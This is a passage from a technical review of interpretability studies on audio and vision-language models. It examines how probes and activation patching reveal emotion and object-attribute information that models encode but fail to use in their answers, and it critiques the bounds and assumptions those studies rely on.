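|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 89.0 | 61.8 | 94.9 |
| Omni | 73.2 | 52.8 | 85.8 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 93.7 | 86.9 | 94.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 60.2 | 46.7 | 82.3 |
| Phi-4-MM | 34.2 | 32.0 | 66.8 |

Emotion is clearly decodable outside the option directions. This can't be a result of giving the probe more inputs, because the selected directions beat random ones in every condition, including all five on VESUS. The selected directions also beat the option directions, but that comparison is unfair because the researchers used emotion labels to choose the selected ones.

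In Audio-Flamingo-3, three random directions give 86.9% accuracy, so information about emotion must be spread widely through the hidden state. Phi-4-MM's option directions are barely more informative than random ones on CREMA-D and no more informative on VESUS.

To fix the coverage gap, the answer has to draw on more of the hidden state. *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026) describes a simple fix that replaces the output head with a single linear layer trained to score emotions, which amounts to using a probe as the model's output.

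### Patching between matched recordings

To test whether the models use this information, Peng and Nuchged paired recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions. They replaced part of one recording's hidden state h with the corresponding part of the other's, h*:

h′ = h + P(h* − h)

P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen set of directions. The researchers compared the four directions of the option rows with four selected outside directions and four random ones. They used four this time because the model could generate any token, so the options' overall level mattered too. The output head fixes the option directions, so the researchers didn't have to search for directions that change the answer. Such searches were the source of Makelov and colleagues' doubts about patching. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

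| Model and corpus | Option directions | Selected outside directions | Random outside directions | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 33.5 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 62.8 |
| Omni, CREMA-D | 36.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 50.8 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3, CREMA-D | 11.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 88.3 |
| Kimi-Audio, CREMA-D | 19.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 35.5 |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 7.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 27.4 |
| Kimi-Audio, VESUS | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 31.4 |

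In all ten conditions, patching the option directions changed more answers than patching random directions did, by 1.8 to 36.3 points. Patching the selected outside directions exceeded the random directions by at most 2.1 points. Patching the option directions moved answers towards the other recording's emotion in eight conditions. Patching the selected outside directions did so only for Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, by 1.1 points.

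Peng and Nuchged conclude that the information they selected is available but has limited influence on the answer. That is right for those four directions, but the results in the last column rule out a broader claim. Replacing the whole state, including everything outside the option directions, changed 88.3% of answers in Audio-Flamingo-3, compared with 11.8% for replacing the option directions alone. The last few layers must therefore rely heavily on something outside those directions. In the eight conditions without Phi-4-MM, replacing the whole state raised the share of answers matching the other recording's emotion by 16 to 84 points, so much of what it transfers is about emotion.

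As with erasing a single direction, the edit to the outside directions may have had little effect because later layers can rely on other copies of the information. For Omni on VESUS, the size of the edit may also matter, since it was only about a fifth as large as the edit to the option directions. For Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, it was more than twice as large, so its weak effect there isn't due to its size.

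The effect of patching also depends on the layer. Peng and Nuchged repeated the test at eight depths of Qwen2-Audio's 32-layer language model, using CREMA-D. At layer 20, patching the selected outside directions changed the answer 3.7 percentage points more often than patching random directions, while patching the option directions changed it 1.9 points more often. Both edits moved the answer towards the other recording's emotion 1.4 points more often than the random control. At layer 31, patching the option directions moved the answer that way 49.8 points more often than the control, and patching the outside directions did so 0.6 points more often.

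Some of the information edited at layer 20 does reach the output. The edit raised the logit of the other recording's emotion by an average of 0.19 relative to the other three options, but that logit rarely became the highest. Later layers may gradually move emotion information into the option directions, though the experiment covered only this combination of model and corpus.

### Loudness, acting and the choice of prompt

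A probe can score well on these recordings without relying on anything as abstract as emotion. In CREMA-D, angry clips are on average 13.7 decibels louder than sad ones, and loudness alone separates the two with an AUROC of 0.98. A classifier that used only ten simple measurements, such as pitch, loudness and duration, identified the four emotions with 64.0% accuracy on CREMA-D and 34.3% on VESUS.

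Peng and Nuchged tried to remove such cues from the selected outside directions. Setting every clip to the same overall loudness changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points, though it left changes in loudness within a clip intact. They also predicted each hidden state's position along the selected directions from the acoustic measurements, subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the rest. These are the results on CREMA-D for two models, in per cent:

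| Removed | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-MM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.9 | 66.8 |
| Ten measurements, linear prediction | 85.6 | 41.3 |
| Twenty measurements, nonlinear prediction | 75.2 | 34.7 |

For Qwen2-Audio, the probe must be using much more than these twenty measurements. For Phi-4-MM, little accuracy remains above the 25% expected from guessing. Loudness is a legitimate clue to anger, so removing it also removes real evidence about emotion. But a model may encode loudness without linking it to anger, and the probe could have learned that link from its training clips. Phi-4-MM has the largest coverage gap in the study, and much of that gap may come from links that the probe learned but the model did not.

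In their earlier paper, *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged traced Phi-4-MM's weakness on emotion to its audio encoder. On VESUS, probes on the encoder never exceeded 52%, below the score for an encoder with random weights. Yet the newer study's probe reached 56.6% at the answer position on the same recordings. The language model gets all its information about the voice from the encoder, so the encoder probes must have missed some of it. Those probes used hidden states averaged over the whole clip, which discards how a voice changes over time.

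Acted speech also makes it unclear what counts as a correct answer. CREMA-D has exactly 1,271 clips each for happy, sad and angry, which suggests that the labels are the emotions the actors were told to express. *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* reports that listeners identified the intended emotion from the audio only 40.9% of the time. They chose among six emotions instead of four and had no training on these actors. Still, a model that heard the voices as people do could score well below a probe that had learned how actors portray each emotion.

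Whether a model uses information about a voice can also depend on the prompt, even when the recording is the same. Qwen2-Audio's descriptions of speaking style barely changed with the voice in the previous experiment, but here it chose the right emotion for 70.3% of CREMA-D clips. Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *VoxEmo*, found that its score on CREMA-D fell by 46.7 points when it was asked to transcribe the words first. They also note that Qwen2-Audio's developers have not disclosed its training data, which may include some of these recordings.

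Four of the five models are built on language models from the Qwen family, and all the recordings are in English. Results may differ for spontaneous speech. *Audio System One Model* (2026) trained a small classifier on features from separate speech and text encoders and tested it on podcasts. The classifier scored 0.072 higher than the best of six audio language models not trained on the task, but only 0.026 higher than one fine-tuned on the same data. On 21 corpora not used in its training, its lead was 0.138 where the words carried no emotion. The comparison doesn't involve the language models' hidden states, so it can't show how much of either gap comes from information those models already contain.

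## Attribute errors: estimating how many come from unused information

A gap between a probe's accuracy and a model's accuracy doesn't show how many of the model's mistakes a better vision encoder would prevent. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, try to estimate this for questions about the colour, material and shape of objects. They divide errors into representation failures, where the model's internal states lack the evidence for the right answer, and utilisation failures, where the states contain that evidence but the model still answers wrongly.

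The second kind, utilisation failures, includes some errors in which the model did use the evidence, despite the word "unused". If the evidence raised the right answer's score but another answer still scored higher, the error would still count as a utilisation failure.

The questions concern 6,074 photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset that records which attributes an object has and which it lacks. A typical question is what colour a traffic light is, with 11 colours to choose from. Questions about material have 15 options, and those about shape have five. The study tested two models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-1.6-7B answered 39.2% of the questions wrongly.

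### A probe based on word rankings

The probe reads the hidden states at the image positions that cover the object, which come before the question and so can't depend on it. At every layer, the researchers apply the logit lens to each position, which ranks the whole vocabulary. They then compute a score for each candidate colour:

score = share of competing colour tokens that rank below this colour's best-ranked token

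Suppose there are only three colours with one token each, and at some position "red" ranks 20th, "yellow" 50th and "blue" 300th. Red scores 1, yellow 0.5 and blue 0. Averaging a colour's scores over the object's positions gives one number per layer, and a logistic regression uses these numbers to predict whether the object has that colour.

This is the attribute part of the probe. The object part compares the object's name with the rest of the vocabulary and learns to distinguish positions inside the object's bounding box from those outside it. The researchers count the evidence as encoded only if both parts detect it.

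The attribute part has only one input per layer, so it has little capacity to learn the task by itself. It still outperformed ordinary linear probes on LLaVA-1.6-7B, with AUROCs of 0.97 against 0.93 for colour and 0.91 against 0.83 for shape. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B the two methods were nearly equal. A version trained on all but one value of an attribute could also detect the value left out of training, so it must be relying partly on the model's own link between the picture and the word.

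The object part was weaker, at 0.90 for LLaVA and 0.81 for Qwen. A probe based on the attention from the object's name to each part of the picture did better, at 1.00 and 0.96. Combining this attention probe with the rank-based attribute part gave the paper's best overall results, 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

These figures measure how well the probe separates attributes that objects have from those they lack, but not how well it detects that evidence for a correct attribute is missing, because no dataset has labels for that. The probe can also find evidence for two colours at once. Among 11 colours with one token each, the second-ranked colour scores 0.9. Veikherman and colleagues ran the probe on the correct answer to each question the model got wrong. Also running it on the model's wrong answer would have shown how often it finds evidence for both.

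### Deriving the bounds

The probe detects evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. The researchers use these figures to estimate the share of errors that are utilisation failures, but some detections may be false. To allow for this, they add noise to the object in each picture and run the probe again.

Consider only the questions the model got wrong. Let u be the share where the evidence is encoded, m the share where the probe finds none, and n the share where it finds none after the noise is added. Let a be the probability that the probe finds none when the evidence is truly absent, and b the probability that it finds none when the evidence is present. Then:

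1. m = b · u + a · (1 − u)
2. m ≥ a · (1 − u), because b · u can't be negative
3. m ≥ n · (1 − u), if a ≥ n
4. u ≥ 1 − m/n

For LLaVA-1.6-7B, m is 15.6% and the paper's lower bound is 77.5%, so n = 0.156 / 0.225, or about 69%. This means the probe finds no evidence in about 69% of the same errors once the object is noisy. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, m is 30.0% and the lower bound is 61.0%, so n is about 77%. The LLaVA value is approximate because the paper's description of the noise experiment gives the detection rate on the original pictures as 86.5%, which would make n 60%.

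The upper bound uses pictures that emphasise the object by blurring everything around it:

u ≤ share detected in the original pictures / share detected in the emphasised pictures

The probe detected evidence in 88.8% of LLaVA's errors after this change, which gives an upper bound of about 95%. This bound likewise depends on an assumption, that the probe detects evidence at least as often when it is truly present as it does in the emphasised pictures. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is not very informative, because blurring the background changed so little.

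### The assumption behind the lower bound

Step 3 holds only if the probe recognises truly absent evidence at least as often as it reports none on the noisy pictures. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, this means a false-positive rate of at most about 31%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the limit is about 23%. If the true rate f is higher, the bound falls to (d − f) / (1 − f), where d is the share of errors with detected evidence:

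| False-positive rate (%) | Lower bound, LLaVA-1.6-7B (%) | Lower bound, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 70 |
| 23 | 80 | 61 |
| 31 | 77 | 57 |
| 50 | 69 | 40 |
| 70 | 48 | 0 |

The claim that most errors are utilisation failures therefore survives a false-positive rate of up to 69% for LLaVA, but only 40% for Qwen.

Scene context could produce false positives, because image positions exchange information and a state at the object's position may reflect its surroundings. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) compared the states at an object's positions with and without the background. The average cosine similarity was 0.57 for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 0.68 for InternVL3.5-14B. The background therefore changes the states a good deal, but the comparison does not show that it adds the right colour or material.

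Models can also name an object from its surroundings alone. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) hid objects behind noise and had to discard pictures in which the model still identified them. If a bathroom scene can suggest a sink, it might also suggest "white" at the sink's position.

Two results from the noise experiment are evidence against a large effect of this kind. The noise covers only the object's bounding box, so the surroundings stay visible. When noise replaced almost all of the object, the probe detected evidence in only 10.4% of LLaVA's original errors, so the surroundings alone rarely trigger it. The bound uses much milder noise, at which people can still identify the object. Some detections at that level are probably correct, so 31% probably overstates the false-positive rate on those pictures. With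 the strongest noise, the formula would give a lower bound of about 83%.

The object's identity is a more serious problem, because a probe may be able to infer the usual colour from it. Suppose the model recognises a distant fire engine but hasn't encoded its colour. The model's image positions might still favour "red", much as probes could decode objects' usual colours from Chen and colleagues' grayscale pictures. In ordinary photographs the usual colour is often correct, so the probe would appear to find evidence that the model never got from the picture. Noise hides the object's identity along with its colour, so the noisy pictures may produce fewer of these false positives than real cases of missing evidence do.

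Veikherman and colleagues give an intuitive argument for the assumption but don't test it. For colour, a simple test would be to turn only the object grey and see how often the probe still detects its original colour. Another would be to place the object in an unusual scene.

Some of the errors may also be disagreements about labels. The researchers merged many descriptions into a few options, so "beige" became white, "tan" became brown and "octagonal" became triangular. A model that calls a beige sofa brown, or an octagonal sign round, is marked wrong. If the probe detects "white" at the sofa, the error counts as a failure to use visual evidence, although the answer was reasonable.

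### Directing attention to the object

If the model has the evidence but doesn't use it properly, making it attend more to the object should help. The researchers increased attention from every text position to the object's image positions, at every layer. They multiplied the weights of these positions by about 7.4, then rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. If the object had 10% of a head's attention before, it would now have 45%.

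The intervention corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had detected evidence and 12% of the other errors. It also turned 4.74% of right answers into wrong ones. The paper doesn't report which model the correction rates come from. If all these rates held for LLaVA-1.6-7B, the intervention would correct about nine answers in every hundred and make about three right answers wrong.

The difference between 25.2% and 12% is evidence that the probe detects something relevant to the answer. But the 12% still needs explaining, because attending to an object shouldn't help if its image positions contain no evidence. The probe may have missed evidence that was there. If so, the true share of utilisation failures is higher than the probe-based estimate, which is still valid as a lower bound.

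Some corrections may also be lucky. A model that switched to a random different option would be right 10% of the time on colour, 7% on material and 25% on shape, so random switching could explain all of the 12% only if nearly every answer changed. But a model that switched to its second-best guess would do better than random, and some of the 25.2% would then be luck too. Directing attention to the wrong part of the picture would have shown how many answers become correct for reasons unrelated to the object, but the researchers report no such control.

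About three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained even when the object's location was supplied. The extra attention may not have addressed the cause of these errors, or the evidence may have been too weak to produce the right answer.

### Studies that place the failure earlier

Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, attribute some errors to a failure to locate or encode the object. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions that require different operations, such as selecting an object or retrieving one of its attributes. They replaced the hidden states at the object's image positions with the average over all image positions, one layer at a time. They measured how much each replacement lowered the log probability of the correct answer, and took the largest drop.

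| Operation | Accuracy (%) | Drop when the model was right | Drop when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting an object | 60.4 | 0.975 | 0.489 |
| Retrieving an attribute | 67.4 | 0.918 | 0.759 |
| Checking a property or relation | 86.4 | 1.134 | 0.995 |

On selection questions, the correct answer depended about half as much on the object when the model was wrong as when it was right. A drop of 0.489 still reduces the probability of the correct answer to about 61% of its previous value, so the answer still depended weakly on the object. The experiment tests whether the model relies on the object's states, not what those states contain, so it doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the bottleneck is perceptual. A model that had encoded the object perfectly but ignored it would give the same result, and Veikherman and colleagues would call that a utilisation failure. The difference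 between right and wrong answers on selection questions didn't appear in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Questions about an object's attribute, such as the colour of a cart, most closely match those in the other study. On these questions, the correct answer depended on the object to a similar degree whether the model was right or wrong. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model finds the object but fails to extract the attribute, which broadly agrees with the idea that the evidence is encoded but not used successfully. However, removing the cart's states removes its identity as well as its colour, so this dependence doesn't establish that the model had encoded the colour.

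In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of question, which requires the model to recognise something and then recall a fact about it. They kept only questions where the model could identify the thing in the picture and could answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. Across seven models, accuracy averaged 84.70% when the question named the thing and 42.05% when the model had to rely on the picture. The gap was widest for handwritten digits. The models answered sums such as "5 + 17" almost perfectly in text, but scored only 31.28% when the 5 was in a picture, even though they could identify it.

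The researchers suggest that recall fails when the internal state lacks the information needed to trigger it, or carries too weak a signal. Their evidence is that when recall failed in LLaVA-Vicuna-7B, the hidden states at the last input position were less similar to those produced when the model was also given the name. Low similarity doesn't show which information is missing, and the image positions may still have contained it, as they did for semantic matches between photographs. The two studies are therefore compatible, since one examined the positions where the picture enters the language model and the other examined the position from which the model produces its answer.

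The layer where information appears matters as well as the position. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) argues that models in the LLaVA family often recognise things too late for normal factual recall. Text models recall facts about a named entity mainly in their early layers, but in three LLaVA-type models, probes could identify the object in a picture well only from the middle or late layers. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B represented the object early, and both lost little or no accuracy when a picture replaced the name.

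To test this explanation, Venhoff and colleagues took questions that the original text models answered correctly and the LLaVA-type models didn't. Patching outputs from the text models' early feed-forward blocks into the vision-language models corrected an average of 35% of the answers. Patching at random positions corrected 16%, so part of the effect doesn't depend on putting the information at the right positions.

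This complicates the estimate for attributes, because the rank-based probe combines all layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe's evidence for colour and for the object rises sharply near the end of the network, where few or no layers remain to use it. An error with such late evidence would count as a utilisation failure even if the model could not have used the information. But the colour may have been present in earlier layers in a form that the logit lens reads poorly.

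### How definitions and tasks change the share

The share of errors attributed to unused information also depends on which information is counted. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) sorted the answers that four models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, gave to questions about famous things and about plants and animals. They first checked whether the model accepted the correct name for what was in the picture and rejected three wrong ones. If the model passed this check but answered the question wrongly, they asked again with the name included.

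In 13.0% to 21.3% of the plant and animal examples, giving the model the species name corrected its answer, so the model contained the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. In another 50.7% to 63.8%, the model identified the species but still answered wrongly when given its name. If only visual information counts, both groups include errors in which the model had what it needed from the picture, but only the first group does if the model must also contain the fact. Veikherman and colleagues exclude questions that require outside knowledge for this reason.

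Text models, including frontier systems, give a similar example. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used prompts instead of probes to decide whether a model had stored a fact. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it in response to at least one of two prompts that reproduced the Wikipedia text preceding it, and as known only if the model answered all four differently worded questions about it. By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Requiring one success for encoding and four for knowledge makes the gap larger than a single standard would.

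Among purely visual questions, some attributes are easier to encode than others. Veikherman and colleagues point out that a small patch of a table can reveal its colour and material, whereas its shape depends on the outline. Their probe was least accurate on shape in both models. Theodoridis and colleagues created traffic scenes and tested six small models on them. From the middle of the vision encoder onwards, linear probes could detect whether an object was present in all six models, but often not which way it was facing. Accuracy also fell quickly for more distant objects. A study of distant vehicles could therefore find far more representation failures than one of colours and materials, even in the same model.
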